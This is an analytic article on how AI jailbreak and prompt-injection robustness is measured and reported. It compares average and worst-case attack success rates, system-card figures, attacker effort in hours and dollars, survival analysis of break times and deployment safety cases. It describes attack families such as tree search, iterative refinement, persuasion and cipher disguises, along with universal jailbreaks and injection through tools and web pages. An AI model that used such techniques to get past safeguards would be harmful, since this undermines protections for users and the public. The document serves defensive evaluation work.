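The worst case may describe an attacker whom nobody faces. Anthropic describes the test with Gray Swan's stronger attacker as a highly permissive threat model rather than an expected one. Preparing for such an attacker can mean letting more of the usual attacks through. If 10,000 attacks arrive in a month and 95% of them are of type A, D1 lets through 345 and D2 lets through 3,000. A company that picks D2 for its better worst case lets through 2,655 more attacks to guard against a change in the mix of attacks that may not happen.

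The difficulty with the average is that attackers control the mix. If a fraction *q* of the attacks are of type B, the average against D1 is

1% + 49% × *q*

This exceeds D2's 30% once *q* passes 59%. Using D1 gives attackers a reason to move towards B, and one person can publish it so that others don't have to discover it themselves. A mix measured before the company introduced D1 is therefore a poor guide to the mix afterwards.

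How much this matters depends partly on how quickly attackers switch to B and how quickly the company fixes the weakness. Suppose attackers need nine weeks to discover B, all of them then switch to it, and the company takes one more week to fix the weakness. If the number of attacks is the same each week, D1's average over the ten weeks is about 8%, far below 30%. If attackers switch within days and the fix takes months, D2 is better.

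Which rate matters also depends on whether each success adds to the harm. For petty fraud, 345 successes do much less harm than 3,000, and an average captures that difference reasonably well. For instructions that could help someone build a weapon, the first success may matter most, and a determined attacker is more likely to look for B than to send another thousand copies of A.

A compromise is to take the worst case over a range of plausible mixes instead of over all attacks. If the company is confident that B will stay below a fifth of the total, it should expect an average of at most 10.8% from D1. This seems more useful than either extreme for high-volume, low-stakes attacks, because the assumption is explicit and can be checked by counting how many attacks of each type arrive. The company can reconsider if B approaches the limit. The calculation still can't account for a type of attack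 that nobody has found.

### What pooling hid in a study of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, first published in June 2026, an attacking model used four families of attack to try to get harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In tree search, the attacker tries several rewordings of a request and develops the most promising ones. In iterative refinement, it rewrites a request after reading each refusal. In persuasion, it reframes the request once, without feedback. The fourth family uses fixed disguises, such as ciphers.

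Across all attempts, the success rate was 2.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for Fable 5. Tree search, the most successful family, reached 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. The pooled rates are low mainly because about 70% of the attempts used fixed disguises, which almost never work on these models. The two adaptive families, tree search and iterative refinement, made up 18% of the attempts on Opus 4.8 and 76% of the successes. On Fable 5, they made up 17% of the attempts and 92% of the successes.

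The study reports higher shares, 94% and 97%, but these include one-shot persuasion, which isn't adaptive. In the pooled rate, a whole tree search and a single disguised message also each count as one attempt. If the red team had tried twice as many fixed disguises, and the new ones had worked as rarely as the old, the pooled rate for Opus 4.8 would have fallen from 2.0% to about 1.2%.

A later revision added Fable 5.1, which was tested only against tree search and persuasion. To compare the three models, the study pools the results for those two attack families over the same 7,826 goals and concludes that Fable 5.1 is the least robust. The table compares that pooled mean with the other two summaries. The study doesn't report how many goals were achieved by at least one of the two attacks, so the last row gives the range consistent with its counts.

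| Summary | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Best single attack | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Goals that fall to either attack | 8.5% to 11.5% | 5.0% to 5.4% | 8.8% to 16.4% |

Fable 5.1 is clearly worse than Opus 4.8 on mean attack success rate, but the two are almost level on the best single attack, which succeeded 685 times against Fable 5.1 and 667 times against Opus 4.8. The difference in the means comes almost entirely from persuasion, which succeeded 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 3.0% against Opus 4.8. An attacker who already has tree search benefits from persuasion only if it works on goals that tree search doesn't achieve. The ranges for the two models overlap, so the published counts don't show whether such an attacker would achieve more against Fable 5.1.

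Fable 5's lead over both models is much firmer. It has the lowest rate on all three summaries, and it did best however many of the five judging models had to vote that an answer was harmful. But Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, and better when three or more were required. The attacking model also changed between rounds, so some of Fable 5.1's apparent decline may come from a better attacker.

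The study argues that Fable 5's lead under tree search comes mostly from empty responses. Fable 5 gave a non-empty response to only 56% of the attempts in the two families, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The rate among answered attempts helps explain how the models differ, but an attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed, so the rate over all attempts better measures what the attack achieves. Refusals should count against the model in a separate test of harmless requests.

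Averages over goals also hid large differences. In pooled results for tree search and persuasion, the attacks succeeded on 21.9% of requests about exploit development against Opus 4.8 and on none against either Fable model. On psychological manipulation, they succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. All these figures are lower bounds, both because the choice of attacks was limited and because the judges received only the responses that an earlier automated scorer had flagged.

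### How system cards report their rates

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 describes its prompt injection tests in enough detail to compare them with these definitions. The model is no longer the company's newest, since Anthropic announced an upgrade in November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The table describes the Fable 5.1 tests. Where it gives two results, the second is with the added safeguards.

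| Test | Source of the attacks | Tries per scenario | Added safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed list from competitions | Up to 15 | None | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 tries |
| Coding | Stronger attacker, trained on the test scenarios | 200 | Off, then probes | 56.87%, then 12.80% | 38 of 40, then 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | Attacker optimised on the test scenarios | 200 | Off, then probes | 0.07%, then 0.07% | 2 of 14, then 2 of 14 |
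| Browser | Built against Opus 4.7 and reused | 10 | Off, then auto mode | 2.64%, then 0% | 10 of 110, then 0 of 110 |

The coding results show why both units belong in the card. The probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters but protected only two of the 40 scenarios. The safeguard would seriously hinder an attacker who can plant only one injection, but would barely affect one with 200 tries. Neither column gives the rate of the best single attack, so readers can't tell whether one injection would work in most of the scenarios or each scenario needed its own.

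An "adaptive" attacker may not have been trained against the model being tested. The card describes the coding and computer-use tests as measuring adversaries who refine their attacks based on interactions with models. However, Gray Swan trained the earlier coding attacker against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, so training had adapted it to the scenarios but not to the models under test. Training it on Fable 5.1 itself would be a harder test.

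As in the browser test, an older model often answered in place of Fable 5.1. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, a cybersecurity classifier sent about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The classifier picks out requests that look like cyberattacks, so it probably left Fable 5.1 with the ones that were easier to resist, and the result isn't good evidence that Fable 5.1 is immune. The 56.87% is a fair measure of the product as users would experience it with the probes off.

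The attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark depends heavily on its list of attacks. The Decoder reported in July 2026 that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. The later card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two results, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic switched on its blocking classifiers for the test, so the rise doesn't show that Opus 5 got worse.

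To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic also leaves out models that competition participants attacked directly. The remaining models are tested only with attacks written for other models, so the rates are probably loose lower bounds on the success rate of a tailored attack.

OpenAI's headline figures are mostly averages over its own tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the test set and scoring stayed the same, the share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement on that mix of requests. These rates cover only the model's own refusals, so they don't give an attack success rate for the whole product.

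OpenAI cites these kinds of offline tests, along with internal and external jailbreak testing, to support its overall claim that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The human testing is closer to a search for the worst case. When testers find a weakness and OpenAI fixes it, the product improves, but this doesn't produce a success rate, and the next tester may find another weakness.

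Another OpenAI figure is purely relative. The GPT-5.6 card reports that the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. On the same traffic, the blocked share could have risen from 1% to 10% or from 9.9% to 99%. The attacker's success rate would fall only slightly in the first case and almost to zero in the second.

OpenAI's results also vary by route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-Red's 0.05% success rate applies to attacks sent directly through chat, and that rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. An attacker who can choose the route will take the weaker one, so the highest rate on any route is a better lower bound on the worst case than the average across routes. OpenAI acknowledges that its latest models had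 already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is partly why it built GPT-Red. Near-zero attack success rates on those tests no longer help to find the worst case.

Google has published less data that fits these definitions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training Gemini on prompt injections from its own automated red-teaming system lowered the attack success rate with little effect on ordinary tasks. VentureBeat found that the launch materials for the later Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no figure.

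VentureBeat also warns against ranking developers by the numbers they publish. It contrasts a robustness score of 0.963 with Anthropic's attack success rate of 31.5% for a browser agent. The 0.963 came from known attacks on one kind of task, while the 31.5% came from an attacker that adapted to the model across 129 browser environments. Converting the first score into a failure rate of 3.7% and comparing it with the second would misleadingly make one system look more than eight times as safe as the other. A developer that tests with a stronger attacker will publish a worse number for the same product, and a buyer who ranks products by these numbers will penalise the developer for the harder test.

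## Measuring the effort an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every AI system whose safeguards it has tested. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible and describes the aim as making them take a lot of effort or money instead. If a persistent enough attacker can break every system, all systems have the same worst-case attack success rate under an unlimited budget, but they may still differ greatly in how much time, skill, money and access an attacker needs.

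Safe makers have long measured security by the effort an attack takes. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood skilled testers with power tools for 30 minutes of working time. Burglars may still be able to open the safe, but the rating helps a shop owner work out how quickly someone has to respond to the alarm.

### Success as a curve over budget

Let *S*(*b*) be the probability that a particular kind of attacker succeeds after spending at most *b*. The budget can be in hours, dollars or attempts, and ASR@*k* is the version that counts attempts. Suppose the bakery is choosing between two chatbots, and that *b* is the number of hours an experienced tester spends trying to get the walnut loaf recipe:

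Chatbot X: *S*(*b*) = 1 − 0.9^*b*

Chatbot Y: *S*(*b*) = 1 − 0.9^(*b*^0.57)

| Hours spent | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 22 | 90% | 46% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 220 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The two chatbots look equally safe in a one-hour test, but reaching a 90% chance of success takes 22 hours against X and 220 against Y. Each further hour against X is as likely to succeed as the first, whereas the tester gradually runs out of good ideas against Y. The chatbots are equally safe against customers who give up after an hour, but a rival bakery that can pay for a few days' work would be much more likely to succeed against X than against Y.

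The curve applies to one level of skill and access, so a novice would have a different curve. In a draft scale for rating jailbreak severity, Anthropic separates expertise in the harmful task itself, such as hacking, from expertise in prompting language models. A jailbreak may require a lot of one and little of the other.

### Three results for Constitutional Classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic published a defence that it has since tested in several ways. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to permit and which to block. One filter checks the user's input. The other scores the protected model's reply as it appears and can stop it midway.

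The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% on automatically generated jailbreak attempts for ten questions about chemical weapons. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

The second comes from people attacking an earlier prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find security flaws. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that worked on all ten. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered every question with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

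The third is a public challenge with eight levels, which The Decoder (2025) reported would run from 3 to 10 February. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 interactions with the system. The system withstood attacks for five days, but four people eventually passed all eight levels, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

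| | Synthetic attacks | Bug bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Revised classifiers | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Demo version |
| Attackers | A program with a fixed list | About 183 people, for pay | 339 people |
| Result | 4.4% of attempts succeeded | No universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours | One universal jailbreak |

The 4.4% is an average-case rate on a fixed attack set, and it could be the same whether or not a universal jailbreak existed. The bug bounty measures how much effort failed to produce one, but the system it tested was too restrictive to sell. The public challenge proves that a universal jailbreak of the demo existed. The five days this took depended on how many people were trying, so they don't show how long one attacker would need. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later cited the 4.4% and a universal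 jailbreak together as the first generation's record, which could lead readers to mistake them for measurements of the same thing.

The criteria for success also differed. An answer in the bug bounty needed half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, while an answer in the synthetic test needed to cover only a quarter of the topics. Many of the best bounty reports succeeded by exploiting the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention the right terms.

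Willison was disappointed that the bounty covered only universal jailbreaks, since a method that gets answers to some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that building a weapon takes many steps and that a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. This is a good reason to count universal jailbreaks separately, but partial ones still matter because attackers can look up a missing step elsewhere and some harms need only one answer.

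Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) again used red teamers recruited with HackerOne's help to test the next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. AISI, CAISI and the nonprofit FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The public had little time to look for one, since the model launched on 9 June and Anthropic suspended access three days later because of US export controls.

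### How long AISI's experts needed

AISI has published the best-known measurements of how long attacks take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for biological misuse. *State of Jailbreaks*, by AISI researcher Davies (2025), gives times for what appears to be the same comparison: 10 minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one.

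The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", but the improvement was less general than that suggests. Davies reports that an attack took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across different companies' latest models. More capable models were hardly any more resistant, and Davies attributes the gains to companies' investment in safeguards for particular kinds of request.

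The latest figures, from 2026, are for cyberattacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for the later GPT-5.6 says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

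Defenses may have kept improving even though the time needed to break them fell from seven hours in 2025 to six in 2026. The first figure is for biology and the second for cybersecurity, where dangerous requests are harder to filter because many look like a security engineer's normal work. The testers have probably also improved. If they now work twice as fast, a system that takes them six hours is harder to break than one that took them six hours before.

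### A price in dollars

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), most of them at FAR.AI, measure effort in money. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mainly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks. An experienced red teamer put together another 500. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity.

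| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These averages divide the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what a careful attacker would spend to find just one:

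cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

This attacker tries each attack on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and tests the remaining attacks on about 100 more. The estimate is higher when the successful attacks are near copies of each other, because they exploit fewer separate weaknesses. For Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, the estimate is $206. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for the same model and domain, apparently using the simpler average.

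The announcement's headline gap is between $58, measured with the less careful method, and over $14,000, measured with the more careful one. By the more careful method, Grok 4.5's median cost across the five domains is $164, which makes the gap at least 86-fold rather than at least 240-fold. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is much more reliable than any single price.

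The prices also cover only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time or the cost of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues accept that, for attackers without the toolkit, the figures show relative difficulty rather than an actual price.

They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Their toolkit found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts had found one in only six hours, which is $3,000 of work even at $500 an hour. OpenAI's updates between the two tests may explain part of the difference, but a jailbreak that is expensive to find by random search isn't necessarily expensive for an expert to find.

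### Whose effort, and how often

The effort an attack takes depends on the attacker as well as the system. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those the experienced red teamer designed. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The red teamer therefore needed fewer attacks per success, by a factor of 12 for Grok 4.5 and 26 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

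A developer that wants to know whether its new safeguard is better than the old one can have the same people attack both. They will learn from the first one they attack, so half of them should start with the old safeguard and half with the new one. The ratio of hours needed to break each safeguard is then a fair comparison, even if a different team would need more or fewer hours for both.

A more serious problem with measuring effort in hours is that attacks can be copied. A jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find may take the next person a minute to paste. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this with two separate scores. "Discoverability" is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and a jailbreak that is already public gets the full score. "Ease of weaponization" is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. AISI's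 hours measure part of discoverability but not ease of weaponization.

Copying a known attack may not work, because developers block attacks that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well for this reason, so they rebuilt the ideas in a new form. How much the effort of finding an attack protects a model therefore depends on how quickly the developer responds. Suppose one person works 40 hours a week on finding jailbreaks, and the developer blocks each one a week after it appears. If a jailbreak takes 200 hours to find, the attacker gets one week of access for every five weeks of searching. If it takes seven hours, the attacker has access about seven days in every eight. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the version people already have, so a successful jailbreak keeps working on it indefinitely.

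Attackers can also avoid the effort by switching to a less capable model, as FAR.AI's announcement points out. Making Fable 5 hard to jailbreak protects only against harms that require Fable 5. The jailbreak that led to the export controls got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same ones.

Automation reduces the effort an attack takes over time. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems, and OpenAI's GPT-Red now does work that used to require human red teamers. Timm and colleagues left such searches out because they can be expensive, but their cost falls with the price of computing. An effort figure should therefore include the date and the tools used, and developers need to repeat the measurement when better tools appear.

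### Break times as survival data

A single break time is also a very imprecise estimate of the average. If an attacker has the same chance of success in every hour, break times follow an exponential distribution, in which very short and very long times are both common. The 95% confidence interval for the true average, given one observed time of six hours, then runs from 1.6 to 237 hours. A ratio of two single times is even less precise. If the 10 minutes and the seven hours each came from one discovery, the observed ratio would be 42, but the 95% interval for the true ratio would run from about 1 to 1,600. These intervals may be too wide, since break times probably vary less among experienced testers who follow a routine.

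Evaluators can have several people or teams attack the system separately, but some will stop before they succeed. Statisticians call the times for those attackers censored, because we know only that success would have taken longer than the time they spent. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, works here too.

Suppose ten testers attack the bakery's chatbot for up to 40 hours each. Four succeed, after 3, 8, 15 and 30 hours. Two give up after 10 hours, and the other four reach the limit. The average of the four successes is 14 hours, which is far too low as an estimate of the effort required because it ignores everyone who failed. The Kaplan–Meier method uses all ten testers by calculating, at each success, what share of those still trying had not succeeded:

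| Hour of success | Testers still trying | Share who continue without success | Estimated share unbroken so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 8 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 15 | 6 | 5/6 | 67% |
| 30 | 5 | 4/5 | 53% |

The last column is the running product of the shares. Subtracting it from 100% gives the success curve *S*(*b*) up to 40 hours. About 47% of such testers would succeed within 40 hours, so the median break time is longer than the test. The method assumes that the two testers who gave up had the same prospects as those who continued. If they gave up because they were making no progress, the 47% estimate is too high.

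When nobody succeeds, the data give only a lower bound on the effort an attack takes. For the bug bounty, the rule of three puts the average time to a universal jailbreak at no less than about 1,600 hours, or 1,100 if the low estimate of the hours is right. But this assumes that one person's hundredth hour is no more likely to produce a jailbreak than another person's first. The 183 active participants spent an average of 26 hours each. If a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of continuous work, most participants stopped long before they could have found it, and the test is weak evidence about a team that works for three months.

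Timm and colleagues treat their missing prices as censored too, which is better than recording them as infinite or leaving them out. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, so the share of such attacks that are universal jailbreaks is probably below 0.3%, and an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. Timm and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that any attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That is too strong, because the bound applies only to the average. If the share were 0.3%, about a quarter of attackers would succeed within their first 100 attacks.

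The same $14,200 appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, the one domain where random search found no universal jailbreak of either. The figure is a lower bound that reflects how long the researchers searched, and a larger unsuccessful search would have raised it. The true price for Fable 5 could therefore be $20,000 or $20 million.

A report on effort should therefore include the unsuccessful attempts and describe the people who made them. For the bakery, it might state that ten testers, each with two years' experience of jailbreaking, tried to get the recipe, and that four succeeded within 40 hours. It might also state that the testers knew how the filter worked but could not see the chatbot's instructions, and that nobody blocked their accounts. A reader could then judge whether a likely thief would have more skill, more time or better access than the testers did.

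## What the figures can justify in a deployment decision

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that reads web pages for its users, and its red team reports that 1% of attacks succeeded. The company decides that this is safe enough. Written out in full, its reasoning needs several premises besides the test result:

1. In the test, 1% of attacks succeeded.
2. The attacks that users will face resemble those in the test.
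3. Attackers can make only a limited number of attempts.
4. Each success does a limited amount of harm.
5. Someone will notice successful attacks soon enough to prevent many more.
6. Therefore the expected harm is low enough to accept.

The test supports only the first premise. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code showed how the second can be false, and the third is false if an attacker can try a thousand rewordings without fearing a ban. The conclusion also depends on how much harm the company will accept, which no test can determine.

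In its simplest form, the calculation behind the argument is

expected harm = number of attacks × attack success rate × average harm per success

### A million pages a day

Suppose the assistant reads a million pages a day and one page in 100,000 is hostile. It then reads ten hostile pages a day, or 3,650 a year. With an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%, the company should expect about 36 compromises a year.

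Now suppose one attacker develops an attack that works 60% of the time, about as often as Rehberger's, and puts it on a page that 1,000 users' agents read. That page alone causes 600 compromises. Over the whole year, agents will have been compromised about 14% of the times they read a hostile page, even though the red team measured its 1% correctly.

| Input | Value in the example | Where the company could get it |
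|---|---|---|
| Pages read per day | 1,000,000 | Its own usage records |
| Share of hostile pages | 1 in 100,000 | Monitoring of real traffic |
| Success rate of ordinary attacks | 1% | A red-team test with similar attacks |
| Success rate of the best attack in use | 60% | A search by adaptive attackers, which gives only a lower bound |
| Agents that read the page before someone blocks it | 1,000 | Its record of detecting and stopping attacks |
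| Harm per success | Not given | A review of what the agent can reach and do |

The red team's 1% is probably the most precise number in the table after the page count, but that precision doesn't help much if the other inputs are guesses. If one page in 10,000 is hostile, the company should expect about 365 ordinary compromises a year, the same number a 10% ASR would produce at the originally assumed share of hostile pages.

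The speed of the company's response can matter more than either. Suppose the 1,000 agents reach the attacker's page over ten days, 100 a day. If the company blocks the page after one day, there are 60 compromises instead of 600. Blocking the page nine days sooner therefore prevents 540 compromises, while halving the ordinary ASR would prevent about 18 compromises a year.

Harm per success can vary just as widely. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks begins with capability gain, which is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. One of its hypothetical examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak has no capability gain today and is rated informational,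 though its success rate could be 100% in both years.

### Why a high rate proves more than a low one

Withholding or restricting a system because of a high ASR can be justified with much less supporting evidence than releasing it because of a low one. Suppose the company will accept at most 100 compromises a year and knows that ordinary attackers will plant at least 3,650 hostile pages. If attacks like theirs succeed more than 2.7% of the time, the company is already over its limit, and cleverer attackers can only add to the total. At an ASR of 1%, ordinary attacks use up about a third of the limit. Whether the total stays below 100 then depends on how often the best attack succeeds and how fast the company reacts to it, and the 1% figure doesn't measure either.

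A high attack success rate is a good reason not to deploy a model only if the test is sound and the threat model is realistic. Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in nearly every coding scenario against Claude Fable 5.1, but under a highly permissive threat model. A company could reasonably use the model anyway if its coding agent reads little outside content and works on a disposable copy of the files. The successful attacks must also cause real harm, as the Log4Shell example shows.

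Developers can also choose a partial release. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but let only a limited group of testers use its full power. Such a restriction makes the second and third premises easier to defend, because OpenAI can choose the users and watch them closely, but it doesn't lower the ASR.

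### Three deployments

The figure that matters most depends on what the system can do when an attack succeeds.

| Deployment | Most useful figure | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot with minor harms | Average ASR on realistic attacks, with the false-alarm rate | Whether to release, and how strict to make the filter |
| Agent that can send money or delete files | Share of scenarios an adaptive attacker breaks with the shipped safeguards on | Which actions need approval or a hard limit |
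| Model with dangerous biological knowledge | Effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, and how long it keeps working | Release, but only as one part of a wider argument |

An average ASR can be enough to choose a filter for the chatbot. Suppose the bakery's chatbot now handles complaints and can issue a $20 voucher. If it gets ten attacks a week and 12% succeed, the bakery loses about $24 a week. The filter also turns away 4% of 10,000 ordinary questions a week. If one in 40 of those 400 customers would have spent $10, the false alarms cost another $100. A looser filter that doubled the ASR and halved the false alarms would cut the total loss from $124 to $98 a week.

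The bakery can rely on the average attack success rate to choose its filter, and on a fixed attack set rerun after each update, only if it limits the harm. If someone posts a trick that always works and 5,000 people each use it to get a $20 voucher, the bakery loses $100,000. A cap of 50 vouchers a week holds the loss to $1,000 a week, whatever the trick.

For an agent that can send money, the limit on each action matters more than any plausible improvement in the ASR. Suppose the agent encounters 3,650 hostile pages a year and 0.1% of the attacks succeed. If each successful attack empties a $50,000 account, the expected annual loss is $182,500. If the agent can send at most $100 without approval, and each successful attack takes only that amount, the expected loss is $365. To achieve the same reduction without the limit, the developer would have to lower the ASR to 0.0002%. By the rule of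 three, demonstrating a rate that low would take 1.5 million independent attempts without a success. For an agent that can delete files, a backup that the agent can't reach similarly limits the damage.

A test can still help a developer decide where to limit an agent. If an adaptive attacker often gets the agent to send email but never to change a password, the developer knows to require approval for sending email first. The developer shouldn't conclude that password changes are safe to leave unguarded, because a better attacker may find a way to cause them.

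OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes limits of this kind for Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The agent asks for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need for a task, and to avoid broad instructions such as reviewing their email and doing whatever is needed. Confirmation stops an attack only if the user rejects the request, so a user who approves nine out of ten malicious requests reduces the number of successful attacks by only a tenth.

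Replacing the user with a classifier brings other problems, even when the developer calls the classifier best-effort, as Anthropic did with auto mode. In a few of the runs that wunderwuzzi described, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. He recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with restricted network access, and keeping passwords and home folders out of it.

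Limiting actions doesn't help with the biological model, because the harm comes from its answers. The average ASR is also a poor guide, since building a weapon takes many correct answers over a long period. The developer needs to know how much work would-be attackers must do to get answers steadily, and whether that is enough to make most of them give up.

### From red-team effort to risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a British defence standard and distinguishes two kinds of case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help much with misuse. Once the model is capable enough, the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent the misuse.

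Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out the second kind for a hypothetical developer. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what the novice would need to ask.
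2. Red teamers try to get answers from the protected model. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.
3. The developer plots, for each red teamer, the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.
4. It adds time for account bans. Red teamers keep their accounts during the test, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds the time that a separate team needed to get round a ban.
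5. An "uplift model" converts the extra time into a change in risk.
6. After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer improves the safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk passes a set limit.

The developer also has to simulate patching. A red teamer with a universal jailbreak could fulfil the whole list of requests in an afternoon, but a novice can use only a few answers a day and may find the jailbreak patched the next day. In the example, the developer therefore updates the safeguards every 24 hours or after every three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

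The fifth step contains the mathematics. Let *a* be the number of people who try each year, *D* the damage from a success, *t* the time a person is willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance that this much time leads to success. Then

risk = *a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*) over everyone who tries

With an unprotected model, a novice makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r* ÷ *Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days,

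*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r* ÷ *Q*)

The novice gets as far as before but takes *E*(*r*) days longer, and some people will give up during that time. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk if the developer had released no model.

In an invented example, ten people try each year. Each needs 100 answers and makes two requests a day. Of those who get all the answers, 1% succeed. The share of people willing to continue for *t* days is e^(−*t*/50).

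| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model, knowledge from other sources | 200 | 1.8% | 0.2 |
| Unprotected model | 50 | 37% | 3.7 |
| Protected model, one day's work to unlock each answer | 150 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Protected model, ten days' work to find one jailbreak that unlocks everything | 60 | 30% | 3.0 |

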